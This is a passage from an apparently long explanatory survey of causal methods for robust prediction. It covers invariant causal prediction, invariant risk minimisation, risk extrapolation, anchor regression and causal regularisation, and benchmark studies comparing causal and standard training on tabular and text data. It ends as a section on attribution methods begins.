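The example has only two subsets to test, {X} and the empty set. If X causes Y, the empty set fails because the variance of Y changed from 1 to 2.92, but {X} passes, so ICP reports X. If Y causes X, {X} fails and the empty set passes, so ICP reports nothing. With only the old environment, both subsets pass trivially and ICP again reports nothing.

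Step 3 limits how often ICP returns a false cause. The set of true direct causes is one of the subsets tested, and it should pass. If it does, the intersection can contain only true direct causes. So if each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset at most 5 per cent of the time, ICP returns a false cause at most 5 per cent of the time, however many subsets it tests.

The guarantee assumes that no environment intervenes on Y and, in the basic version, that no hidden variable confounds Y with its causes. The user does not need to know which inputs the environments changed, or how. The user may also create environments by splitting one dataset on a variable that Y cannot affect, such as an earlier event. Splitting on Y itself would change the relation between Y and its causes.

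Peters and colleagues give an example from experiments in which biologists disabled yeast genes one at a time. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in these experiments than in ordinary yeast, so the empty set of causes fails the test. The difference is no longer significant given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, so the set containing only YPL273W passes, making that gene a possible cause. ICP reports it as a cause only if every other set that passes also contains it.

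An empty answer can mean that none of the inputs is a cause, or that the environments were too similar to tell. ICP can also return an empty answer when someone has intervened on every cause. Peters and colleagues give an example like this one: Y = A + B + noise and B = −A + noise, where A and the noise in B have the same distribution with mean 0. Without interventions, the two A terms cancel, and Y equals the noise in B plus its own noise. Setting A to 0 does not change Y. Setting B to 0 leaves Y equal to A plus noise, which has the same distribution as before. Because Y's distribution is the same in all three environments, the empty set passes, and ICP misses both causes. If the interventions had moved A and B away from their usual means, ICP would have found both, given enough data.

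A duplicated input causes a similar problem. If a dataset records a patient's weight in both kilograms and pounds, and weight is a cause, either column passes on its own, and the intersection contains neither. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, note that the intersection often collapses to the empty set. They calculate a probability for each subset S instead:

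P(S | data) ∝ P(S) · Π g(y | x_S) / pₑ(y | x_S)

The product runs over all cases in all environments. The numerator comes from one model of Y fitted to the pooled data, and the denominator from a separate model for each environment. If S is invariant, the pooled model predicts as well as the separate ones and the ratio stays near 1. Otherwise the product shrinks as data accumulate. The proof that the probability concentrates on the correct subset assumes that only one subset is invariant.

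The number of subsets doubles with each input and passes a billion at 30 inputs. Wu and colleagues avoid searching every subset by using an approximation, which they ran on 6,169 genes. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) points out that the data at hand rarely show whether to trust the output of a causal discovery method, so even a confident answer is hard to check.

A glucose reading and breakfast can give the clinic invariant predictions of diabetes without being causes of it. Suppose a second clinic enforces fasting. The slope on the reading alone is 0.0126 at the old clinic and 0.0168 at the new one, so that subset fails the invariance test. The other three subsets pass. The diabetes rate is 15 per cent at both clinics, breakfast alone doesn't help predict diabetes at either, and the formula that uses both inputs is the same at both. These three subsets have no input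 in common, so ICP correctly reports no causes. But anyone who wants a diagnosis would use the subset with both inputs, which is invariant here and predicts well.

### Invariant risk minimisation

ICP chooses among inputs that somebody has already defined. In a photograph the inputs are pixels, and no subset of pixels causes an animal to be a cow. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed a method that learns its own features. Suppose that cows stand on grass in 80 per cent of the pictures from one country and 90 per cent of those from another. Grass predicts cows in both countries, but to different degrees, and a method that keeps the two sets apart could detect the difference. Standard training pools and shuffles the pictures, which discards the information about which country each came from.

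Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the model in two. A function Φ turns the input into features, and a function w turns the features into a prediction. With Rₑ for the average error in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

where w must be the best possible function of the features Φ in every environment separately.

If the features include grass, the best w differs between the countries, because grass should get more weight where it predicts Y better. The constraint therefore favors a Φ that excludes grass. For the usual error measures, the constraint means that the average of Y given the features must be the same in all environments.

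The constraint is expensive because checking it means solving a separate minimisation for each environment at every step of training. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1. It makes Φ the whole predictor and reduces w to a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies Φ's output:

minimise Σ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative shows whether scaling all predictions up or down could reduce the error in an environment. If it is zero in every environment, changing w would not reduce the error in any of them.

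We can check this on the table above. For the predictor bX and squared error, the derivative is −2b × (covariance − b × variance of X), which is always zero at b = 0. If Y causes X, the only other zero is at b = 0.8 in the old environment and b = 0.2 in the new one, so only b = 0 makes the derivative zero in both. If X causes Y, b = 0.8 also makes it zero in both. The error term in the objective rules out b = 0 when a better predictor is available.

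Arjovsky and colleagues' main example has a cause X₁ and an effect X₂ of the same outcome:

X₁ := noise with variance s

Y := X₁ + noise with variance s

X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

The training environments have s = 10 and s = 20. Regressing Y on both inputs gives X₂ a weight of s/(s + 1), which is 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other. Pooling the environments gives X₂ a weight of 0.94 and X₁ a weight of 0.06. If someone sets X₂ to a million, the prediction is off by more than 900,000. Regressing on X₁ alone gives a slope of 1 in both environments. ICP cannot find this solution because it also requires the noise in Y to have the same distribution in every environment, and here the distribution differs. IRM requires only that the average of Y given its causes stay the same and that the noise have limited variance.

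Across *all* environments that meet these conditions, an invariant predictor can use only the direct causes of Y. But IRM uses only the training environments. At the two clinics, it would select the predictor that uses the reading and breakfast, neither of which causes diabetes. Suppose a third clinic has a less precise meter, with a noise variance of 400 instead of 100. The slope on the breakfast-corrected reading is then 0.0084 at that clinic and 0.0168 at the other two, so the only invariant linear predictor left is a constant 15 per cent. Adding the third clinic stops the model from relying on variables that don't cause diabetes, but it also makes the model useless for diagnosis.

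Not every task needs this treatment. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that when people label photographs by looking at them, the pixels cause the label, and this relation is likely to be much the same everywhere. Standard training should then do well with enough data. This reasoning doesn't apply when the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result, because nobody produced the label by looking at the image.

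### Too few environments, too weak a penalty

With few training environments, a shortcut can satisfy the constraint. Suppose again that X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Let X₁ have variance 1 and the noise in Y have variance 3, and let X₂ equal cY plus noise of variance 8, where c is 1 in one environment and 2 in the other. The slope of Y on X₂ is 4c/(4c² + 8), which is 1/3 for both values of c, so the predictor X₂/3 is invariant across the training environments. Its mean squared errors are 2.67 and 1.33, while the causal predictor X₁ has an error of 3 in both, so IRM selects the shortcut. If c is −1 in a new environment, the error of X₁ is still 3, but that of X₂/3 rises to 8.

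I picked numbers that make the slopes match exactly, but the problem is more general.

With the same two values of c, if the noise variance in X₂ is below 12.5, some mixture of X₁ and X₂ passes in training and has a lower total error than X₁ alone.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that linear IRM finds a truly invariant predictor given about d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent directions that Φ keeps. This comes to three environments for the example above, where d = 2 and r = 1. For 100 inputs, it comes to 199 if Φ keeps one direction and 100 if it keeps ten. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models, though two environments were often enough in their experiments.

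Rosenfeld and colleagues' main criticism of IRM, in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), concerns the number of environments it needs. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, summarise the result as showing that IRM can fail to remove shortcuts unless there are more environments than spurious features. A photograph can have many spurious features, but few datasets have more than a handful of environments. The strength of a shortcut must also vary between environments, because IRM cannot reject one that is equally strong in all of them. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, deliberately varied the shortcuts in their training texts, and IRM then beat standard training in all nine tests where the shortcut was reversed.

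A further weakness of IRMv1 is that its penalty depends on one averaged number per environment, so errors can cancel. Suppose a model outputs 1 for half of the cases and 2 for the other half. The true averages for these groups are 1 and 2 in one environment, and 3 and 1 in another. The derivative in the second environment is proportional to 1 × (1 − 3) + 2 × (2 − 1) = 0, so the penalty is zero, although the model is wrong about both groups. Arjovsky and colleagues knew that such predictors could escape the penalty, and left open whether the error term would always eliminate them. Kamath and colleagues report in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that it does not always do so, and that IRMv1 can settle on a predictor that is not invariant.

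An invariant predictor can also leave out causes. Suppose Y = A + B + noise, where A and B are independent and B has the same distribution in every training environment. A predictor that uses only A is invariant in training, but if B later rises by 5, its predictions will be 5 too low on average. Salaudeen and Koyejo address this by learning a second set of features that captures whatever else helps predict Y, and requiring the two sets to be independent given Y. A and B can't then be in different sets, because Y is a collider, which makes them dependent given Y. Salaudeen and Koyejo prove that if the causes of Y influence its effects only through Y, this requirement and invariance together recover all the causes and nothing else. The method can fail if that assumption is false, or if the effects of Y happen to give an invariant predictor themselves.

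### Comparing errors instead of predictors

Risk extrapolation drops w altogether and asks only that the model be equally accurate everywhere. In its simplest form, the objective is

average of Rₑ over the environments + β × variance of Rₑ across the environments

The hope is that if a predictor's error does not change between the training environments, it will not change much in an environment that differs from them in the same respects but more strongly. In the two-variable example, requiring equal errors gives the right answer whichever variable is the cause. If X causes Y, the errors of the predictor bX are 0.36 + (0.8 − b)² and 0.36 + 4(0.8 − b)², which are equal only at b = 0.8. If Y causes X, the errors are equal only at b = 0.

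Risk extrapolation depends on Y being equally noisy in all environments. Arjovsky and colleagues' example violates this assumption. The causal predictor X₁ has an error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the method penalises it heavily. Using X₂ as the prediction gives an error of exactly 1 in both. Risk extrapolation therefore favours the effect, X₂, over the cause, X₁.

### Anchor regression and causal regularisation

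Two methods for linear prediction give up the search for a perfectly invariant model and let the user choose how much protection to buy. Anchor regression uses a measured variable, the *anchor*, that influences the system from outside, such as the hospital a patient attends. It splits the prediction errors into a part that the anchor can predict linearly and a remainder, and minimises

mean square of the remainder + γ × mean square of the part predicted by the anchor

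At γ = 1, anchor regression is ordinary least squares. A larger γ makes the errors depend less on the anchor, which protects against stronger shifts of the kind the anchor produces. The method assumes a linear system in which the anchor's influence is added to the variables.

If the anchor is just a label for one of two environments, the γ term penalises only the difference between the average errors in the two. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* that this single restriction cannot determine two coefficients. In the two-variable example, it cannot determine even one, because X and Y have mean 0 in both environments. The average error is therefore zero for every slope b, and the γ term does not reflect the change in the variance of X.

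Causal regularisation uses variances and covariances, so it does notice. It looks for coefficients at which the difference in error between the environments is stationary, meaning that a small change in the coefficients would alter the error equally in both. With a single input of mean 0, the solution is

b* = difference in covariance / difference in the variance of X

If Y causes X, this is (0.8 − 0.8)/(4 − 1) = 0. If X causes Y, it is (3.2 − 0.8)/(4 − 1) = 0.8. Each value is the true causal effect of X on Y in that case.

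The original method required one environment to be free of interventions and the data to come from a linear system. Berarducci and colleagues remove both conditions. Their estimate minimises

½ × (sum of the errors in the two environments) + (γ/2) × D(b),

where D(b) grows with the squared distance from b*, and grows fastest in the directions in which the inputs differ most between the environments. For the two-variable example, D(b) = 3(b − b*)². If X causes Y, the estimate is 0.8 at every γ. If Y causes X, it is 1.6/(5 + 3γ):

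| γ | Estimated slope if Y causes X |
|---|---|
| 0 (least squares on the pooled data) | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.08 |
| very large | 0 |

The objective also equals the predictor's worst error over a defined class of new environments. The class contains every distribution in which no weighted sum of the inputs and Y has a mean square above a limit. That limit is the average mean square over the two training environments plus γ/2 times a measure of how much they differ. This guarantee requires only that the mean squares be finite, so it holds even if the data do not come from a causal system.

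Interpreting b* as a causal effect requires several more assumptions. The average of Y given its direct causes must be linear and the same in all environments. The average product of each input with the error of the causal predictor must also be the same in all environments, and the environments must differ in every direction of the inputs. Berarducci and colleagues give an example where the second environment also shifts Y directly. The true causal coefficients are 1 for a cause of Y and 0 for an effect of Y, but the estimates approach 0.44 and −0.92. These estimated coefficients are still stable in the sense of the guarantee and may suit a user who needs only predictions, but they would not reliably show what happens when someone changes the inputs.

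### When the causal variables are hidden

The methods so far, apart from IRM and its relatives, take as inputs variables that could plausibly be causes. *Causal representation learning* starts from data such as images, in which the causal variables are hidden. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) assume that a structural causal model generates the hidden variables Z and that an unknown function g turns them into the observation, X = g(Z). The aim is to recover Z from X, and preferably also the arrows between the parts of Z.

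Unlabelled observations alone cannot do this. Imagine photographs of a ball on a wall, where Z₁ is the ball's horizontal position and Z₂ its vertical position, both independent and normal with variance 1. The positions form a round cloud. Now describe each photograph by the ball's position along the two diagonals:

D₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and D₂ = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2

D₁ and D₂ are also independent and normal with variance 1, and they also fully determine the photograph. Any other rotation works too. A network that reconstructs every photograph perfectly may have learned any of these descriptions, and more photographs will not help distinguish between them. The choice matters for causal questions because "move the ball right and keep everything else fixed" means something different in each description.

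An intervention can show which description is correct. Suppose someone takes a second set of photographs after increasing the variance of the horizontal position to 4 and leaving the vertical position alone. In the original description, one variance has changed and the variables are still independent. In the diagonal description, both variances have risen to 2.5 and the covariance has gone from 0 to 1.5. If we assume that the intervention changed only one hidden variable and that the two are otherwise independent, only the horizontal and vertical axes fit.

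Even then, the photographs don't determine the order of the variables or whether position should be measured in centimetres or inches. Li and colleagues therefore count the variables as identified if each learned variable is an invertible function of exactly one true variable, in any order. A weaker and often more realistic standard requires only that groups of variables be separated from one another.

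This reasoning depends on the assumption about the intervention. If the person had stretched the cloud along a diagonal, the same reasoning would have picked out the wrong axes. Other methods instead assume that hidden variables have few arrows between them, that their distribution depends on a known label or on the previous moment in time, or that separate groups of variables generate separate parts of the image. Li and colleagues turn each of these assumptions into a penalty added to an ordinary training objective, such as reconstructing the image.

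### Agents that adapt

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt study what an agent must have learned if it makes good decisions even when its environment changes. They define these changes, called *shifts*, as interventions on the process that generates the agent's data. The agent's regret is the amount by which its decisions after a shift fall short of the best possible ones. Researchers already knew that an agent with a good causal model can keep its regret low. Richens and Everitt prove the converse, that an agent whose regret stays below a bound for a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the data-generating process. If the agent always decides optimally, the model is exact.

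The proof extracts the causal model from the agent's decisions. The two-variable example shows roughly how. Suppose an agent is told that someone has set X to 1 and is asked for its best estimate of Y. If it answers 0.8 rather than 0, it is treating X as a cause of Y. With enough such questions, an observer can work out the arrows and the strength of each effect. Richens and Everitt tested this on synthetic data and recovered causal structure from how an agent's policy changed under shifts.

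The theorem has little bearing on ordinary predictors, because they do not meet its condition. A model that predicts Y as 0.8X is optimal on the original data whether X causes Y or Y causes X, so its accuracy there is no evidence that it has learned the direction. Good performance after one or two shifts is not evidence either, since the theorem requires a large set of them. The theorem also does not provide a way to train an agent that adapts this well. And because it recovers the causal model from behaviour, it does not show where in a network such a model would be, or whether anyone could find it by looking at the weights.

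## Do models trained toward causal structure predict better in new settings?

Researchers who train models toward causal relations usually hope the models will keep working when conditions change. Theory supports this hope under certain assumptions, but on most real datasets, standard training on all available inputs has done at least as well. Much of the debate since has been about which assumptions fail.

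### The worst-case guarantee

Suppose that Y depends on its direct causes plus independent noise, and that the dataset records all of these causes. Suppose also that a new environment can set any input to any value but cannot change the equation for Y. A predictor that applies the causal function to the direct causes then has the same mean squared error in every environment, equal to the variance of the noise. Any other linear predictor gives at least one input the wrong weight, so an environment that sets this input to an extreme value can make the error arbitrarily large. The causal predictor therefore has the lowest worst-case error.

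A causes-only model can still predict poorly in a particular environment. In Martin and Haufe's breakfast example, diabetes has no recorded cause, so such a model predicts a 15 per cent chance of diabetes for everyone. Its mean squared error is 0.1275, compared with 0.042 for the linear predictor that uses the glucose reading and breakfast. Used as a yes-or-no test, it classifies every patient as not having diabetes, which is right for 85 per cent of patients but misses every case of the disease. A test based on the exact probability of diabetes given both inputs is right for about 98 per cent.

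The constant prediction beats the non-causal two-input predictor only after a large change. Suppose the meter at a new clinic reads k units too high. This adds 0.0168k to each of the two-input predictor's estimates and raises its squared error to 0.042 + (0.0168k)². That is more than the constant prediction's error of 0.1275 only when k exceeds about 17. For comparison, diabetes adds 40 units to the reading.

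### Sixteen tasks with real data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset had several domains, or environments, and they kept at least one out of training. In the income task, the domains were regions of the United States, and the test region was New England. In the unemployment task, the domains were levels of education, and the test group was people without a high school diploma.

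They sorted the features using published research, government sources and the advice of a medical practitioner. A feature was *causal* if it almost certainly affects the target and the reverse is hard to argue. The *arguably causal* set added features whose influence is plausible but uncertain, or may run both ways. A feature was *anti-causal* if the target almost certainly affects it. For diabetes, the groups included:

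| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Causal | Education, former smoking, sex, marital status |
| Added in the arguably causal set | Obesity, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health |
| Anti-causal | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke, health insurance |

The strict causal sets were small. They contained 4 of the 25 features for diabetes, and 5 of 7,491 for deaths in hospital.

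On each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained tree ensembles, neural networks and several methods designed to be robust to distribution shift. For the eight tasks with enough training domains, they also used invariant risk minimisation (IRM), risk extrapolation and three related causal methods. They tuned each method over 50 trials and chose models by their accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The main results cover about 42,000 models.

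In all 16 tasks, models using all features had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in both the training domains and the new one. Models using the arguably causal features were also more accurate than those using only the strictly causal features in every task. In seven tasks, the models using only causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less in a new domain with all features than with causal features. It fell less with causal features only for hospital deaths, where the models predicted the same label for everyone and so had little accuracy to lose.

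Five tasks had anti-causal features, which are effects of the target. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the view that anti-causal features are mainly a source of unstable shortcuts.

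None of the special causal methods improved on standard training with the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks. Algorithms that look for causes in the data did no better. Invariant causal prediction identified any causes in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which infers causal arrows from patterns of statistical independence, did so in four of 14. For unemployment, it selected the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause, though this is more plausibly an effect of being unemployed.

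Because sorting the features relied on judgement, Nastl and Hardt also removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. The only exception to the pattern was ASSISTments, a task to predict whether students answer a question correctly, where accuracy in the new domain rose when the model was not given the skill the question tested. That skill surely affects the answer, so the exception does not support the case for causal features either.

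These results agree with earlier ones on images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) compared methods for domain generalisation, the task of predicting well in a domain absent from training. Nastl and Hardt report that none of these methods, including IRM and risk extrapolation, consistently beat standard training.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple explanation. If the domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome everywhere, then the best prediction for each kind of person is the same in every domain. Dropping features would not improve a model that has learned these predictions from all of them.

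### Which features were stable?

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the tasks where causal features had done worst: income, public health coverage and voting. They used Nastl and Hardt's own measurements of how much each feature's relation to the target changed between domains. That relation changed a great deal for many features labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, and barely changed for many non-causal features. They conclude that the features had been misclassified or that there were hidden confounders, and that Nastl and Hardt's study shows a failure of the theory's assumptions rather than of causal prediction itself.

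A feature can be a cause even if its relation to the target changes between settings. The theory guarantees stability only when all direct causes are considered together, so the relation between one cause and the target can change when another cause is missing. A cause's effect can also differ from place to place. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but helped much less in California.

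To show when causal features do win, Machlanski and colleagues generated data from

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature and r is a list of non-causal ones. (The equation describes a correlation with r here, not a causal assignment.) They trained linear models with s = 1. When s was still 1 in the test data, the model with all features did better, and when s was −1, the model with only x did.

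Suppose r has mean 0 and is independent of x, and let v be the variance of b·r. Apart from the noise, the model with all features has a squared error of (1 − s)²v and the model with only x has s²v, so the model with all features predicts better whenever s is greater than ½. A non-causal relation is therefore worth using as long as it keeps more than half of its original strength, however strong it was. This makes the benchmark results less surprising, because moving from one American region to another will seldom reverse a relation or even halve it.

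The reply narrows the causal claim considerably. If causal features help only when the non-causal relations have changed a lot, a developer needs to know how much they will change. Machlanski and colleagues could see how much they had changed only because data from the new domains already existed. Nastl and Hardt agree that their results do not contradict the theory, but argue that its supporters should now provide real benchmarks where the methods work.

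### Hidden confounders that shift

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, trace the same results to a hidden confounder U that affects both the inputs and the outcome and whose distribution differs between environments. The equations in one of their synthetic tests are

X := 0.3U + noise

Y := X − 2U + noise

with U averaging −2 in one training environment and 2 in the other. To keep the arithmetic simple, let U be constant within each environment, give the noise in X a standard deviation of 0.2, and leave out the noise in Y. In the first environment, X averages −0.6 and Y averages 3.4. In the second, the averages are 0.6 and −3.4. Within each environment, Y rises by 1 when X rises by 1. But the environment with the higher X has the much lower Y, and the slope in the pooled data is

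(0.04 − 2.04) / (0.04 + 0.36) = −5

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data runs opposite to the trend in every group. Reddy and colleagues report that IRM, risk extrapolation and Group DRO (which minimises the error in the worst training group) also get the direction wrong.

The pooled slope of −5 has the wrong sign for the effect of raising X, but it can still predict Y better than the correct causal slope in some new settings. Suppose U is 4 in a new environment, so that X averages 1.2 and Y averages −6.8. The pooled predictor gives −6.0 on average, while a predictor with the causal slope, Y = X, gives 1.2. The pooled predictor is far closer because X also carries information about U. If U is 0 instead, Y = X is exactly right and the pooled predictor has a squared error of 1.44.

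There is a remedy that gets both right. Let M be the average of X in the environment, and give it to the model as a second input. Since M = 0.3U, the regression finds

predicted Y = X − 6.67M

The slope on X is now 1, and in the environment with U = 4 the average prediction is 1.2 − 8 = −6.8. This needs no labels from the new environment, but it does need enough cases from it to estimate M, and the relation between U and M must stay the same. In a similar test, Reddy and colleagues found that such summary statistics recovered the right direction, and that adding other variables influenced by U reduced the error further. So a non-causal feature can be useful because it carries information about an unrecorded cause.

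The evidence that this explains the real benchmarks is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimated how strongly the outcome depends on the environment once the inputs are known, and took strong dependence as a sign of hidden confounding. But differences in food stamp rules between states would produce the same dependence without any confounder. Their estimates also can't be right as they stand, because they give 2.13 for diabetes, and a yes-or-no label contains at most 1 bit of information. They also asked GPT-4o to list possible hidden confounders for each task, which gave plausible candidates but no measurements.

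Their general theorem also needs further conditions to hold. According to the theorem, under hidden confounding, the information a prediction gives about Y depends only on the information the features give about Y within each environment, minus whatever the prediction loses. But if X in the example were always −0.6 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, it would give no information about Y within either one, yet it would still identify the environment a case came from, and therefore whether Y is high or low.

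### What happened to IRM on the tabular tasks

Reddy and colleagues also measured accuracy on tasks from the same tabular benchmark with Nastl and Hardt's groups of features. These are average percentages over five random choices of settings:

| Method | New domain: causal | New domain: arguably causal | New domain: all | Training domains: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble (XGBoost) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 85.2 |
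| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 83.6 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 | 78.4 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 71.2 |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 59.7 |

Most of the gain comes from adding the arguably causal features to the strictly causal ones. Adding all the remaining features helps little, and it slightly lowers accuracy for three of the five methods. The figures are stronger evidence against using very small feature sets than for using every feature.

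In a second comparison, on five tasks, Reddy and colleagues tuned the methods. The neural network reached 80.9 per cent in the new domains, Group DRO 79.6 and IRM 65.5, so poor settings alone do not explain IRM's low scores.

IRM's results suggest that it often learned nothing. Its accuracy on diabetes in the training domains averaged 42.5 per cent over five runs, with a standard deviation of 36.5. A network would produce both numbers if about 87 per cent of the people had no diabetes and it gave everyone the same answer in each run, "no diabetes" in two runs and "diabetes" in three. The figures for the new domain fit the same pattern. For income, food stamps and unemployment, IRM's accuracy did not vary between runs, which also suggests a constant answer.

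The practical version of IRM allows this, because an output of zero satisfies its penalty in every environment. Outputs very close to zero could then fall on either side of zero by chance. If this happened, the tabular scores are weak evidence of how well a model would predict from features that IRM had correctly identified as invariant. They still show that the method can easily fail on ordinary data, even after tuning.

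### Text with built-in shortcuts

IRM did much better in the text experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues. The three tasks were predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, identifying the topic of a news article, and classifying a plot description as a thriller or a romance. They added three kinds of shortcut to each task, making nine configurations.

In the first kind, the label produces the shortcut. For book reviews, the team inserted "moon" or "sun" before common words such as "the" and "of". The inserted word agreed with the label in 70 per cent of cases in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other, and none in the test data. In the second kind, a hidden common cause affects both the label and the inserted text. In the third, the team selected examples so that a feature of the text, such as the length of plot descriptions, correlated with the label.

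| Task | Shortcut | Training conditions: standard | Training conditions: IRM | Reversed: standard | Reversed: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | From label | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Book reviews | Confounding | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Book reviews | Selection | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| News | From label | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| News | Confounding | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
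| News | Selection | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Plots | From label | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Plots | Confounding | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Plots | Selection | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points when the shortcut was reversed, and lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points when it was not. In several rows, standard training did far worse than guessing because the model followed a shortcut that now pointed to the wrong answer.

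The researchers built these tests to meet IRM's requirements. They deliberately varied only the shortcut between the training environments and completely reversed it in the test data. They kept DistilBERT, the language model that encodes the text, frozen and trained only a linear layer on top. This allowed a clean comparison of the two training objectives, but developers usually adjust the whole network, and a more flexible model may satisfy IRM's penalty without dropping the shortcut.

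The confounding results are the least secure. In a preliminary search for a penalty strength, standard training did better than IRM in the new conditions on all three tasks with this kind of shortcut. At the strength the team chose, standard training led by two to five points. This doesn't fit well with the main table, where IRM does better on all three tasks.

Grunenwald and colleagues also ran two tests with more realistic shortcuts. In one, the model had to tell two professions apart from short biographies in which gender correlates with profession. They resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype in 99 per cent of cases in one training environment and 80 per cent in the other, then reversed the correlation for the test. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.4 per cent with standard training to 78.8 per cent with IRM. Every pair improved, by between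 7 points (DJs and paralegals) and 57 points (professors and psychologists), but accuracy for attorneys and paralegals remained below chance, at 47.1 per cent. The correlation occurs naturally, but the researchers again created its change between environments.

In the other test, the team added actors' names to film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman's to positive reviews and Adam Sandler's to negative ones.

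| Reviews in the test | Standard | IRM, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No added name | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Name contradicts the label | 57.4 | 67.1 |

With the strong penalty, IRM's predictions depended much less on the names, but its accuracy fell by about four points on ordinary reviews and from 73.9 to 70.4 per cent over the whole test set. A penalty ten times weaker raised overall accuracy slightly, to 74.5 per cent, but left much of the sensitivity to names. The language model had already learned meanings for the names, so a penalty that suppresses their influence can apparently also suppress useful information about sentiment.

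### What separates success from failure

The tabular and text studies asked different things of the same method.

| | Tabular tasks | Text experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between training environments | Whatever differs between regions or groups of people | Mainly the strength of one shortcut |
| Non-causal relations in the test | Many still hold | The shortcut is reversed |
| Basis for choosing settings | Accuracy in the training domains | Accuracy under the new conditions |

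Earlier work on text suggests that the first row matters a lot. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, Dranker and colleagues (2021) found that IRM helped little in judging whether one sentence follows from another when the environments were natural genres of text. IRM did better when they built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

The useful relation must also stay the same in the new setting, and it may not if the label causes the input. Suppose the diabetes rate at the clinic doubles from 15 to 30 per cent, while meals and the meter stay the same. A patient whose reading and breakfast used to imply a 50 per cent chance of diabetes now has about a 71 per cent chance. No single predictor is right for both rates. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the classes balanced. They also kept the distribution of the hidden confounder fixed and changed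 only how closely the inserted text followed it. Their success with confounding is therefore compatible with Reddy and colleagues' argument, which concerns changes in the confounder itself.

Choosing the settings may be the hardest part in practice. IRM was less accurate than standard training under the training conditions in all nine configurations, so a developer who picked the model with the best accuracy under those conditions, as Nastl and Hardt did, would have rejected it each time. Grunenwald and colleagues chose their penalty strength using accuracy under the new conditions. A developer without data from the new conditions can choose IRM only on the belief that the shortcut will change.

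A few labelled cases from the new setting make it easier to decide which features a model should use. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone. One symptom looks different in the new population, but a second may not. If the second is unchanged, a model that uses it along with the causes is also invariant, and predicts better than a model that uses only the causes. The developer can train both models on the plentiful old data and use the new cases to choose between them.

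For linear regression, they show how far apart the candidates' errors must be for this to work. With k candidates and n labelled cases from the new setting, the gap between the best candidate and the others must be at least of the order of

log k / n

If the gap is smaller than that, no method can reliably exploit the best candidate. Plain cross-validation may need a gap on the order of 1/√n, which is ten times larger than 1/n when there are 100 cases. Large changes in the causal system produce large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful after a large shift. Kostin and colleagues add that a model built for the worst case can be a poor choice for one particular place, where it should be compared with whatever predicts best there.

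Some recent methods favour causal features without having to establish that a feature is a cause before using it. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) estimates a causal graph and uses it to guide a program that builds new features from old ones. The program favours direct causes but may use any feature. In tests with artificial and natural shifts, its loss of performance was up to four times smaller than that of a similar program without the graph. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) scores sets of features by their average error and by how much the error varies between environments. It also reports better predictions under shift than competing selection methods.

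## How do attribution methods score the inputs behind a prediction?

However a developer has trained a model, a user may want to know which inputs led to one particular prediction. An attribution method answers with a score for each input. The methods measure different things, and they disagree even about a function as simple as

f(a, b) = 2a + ab

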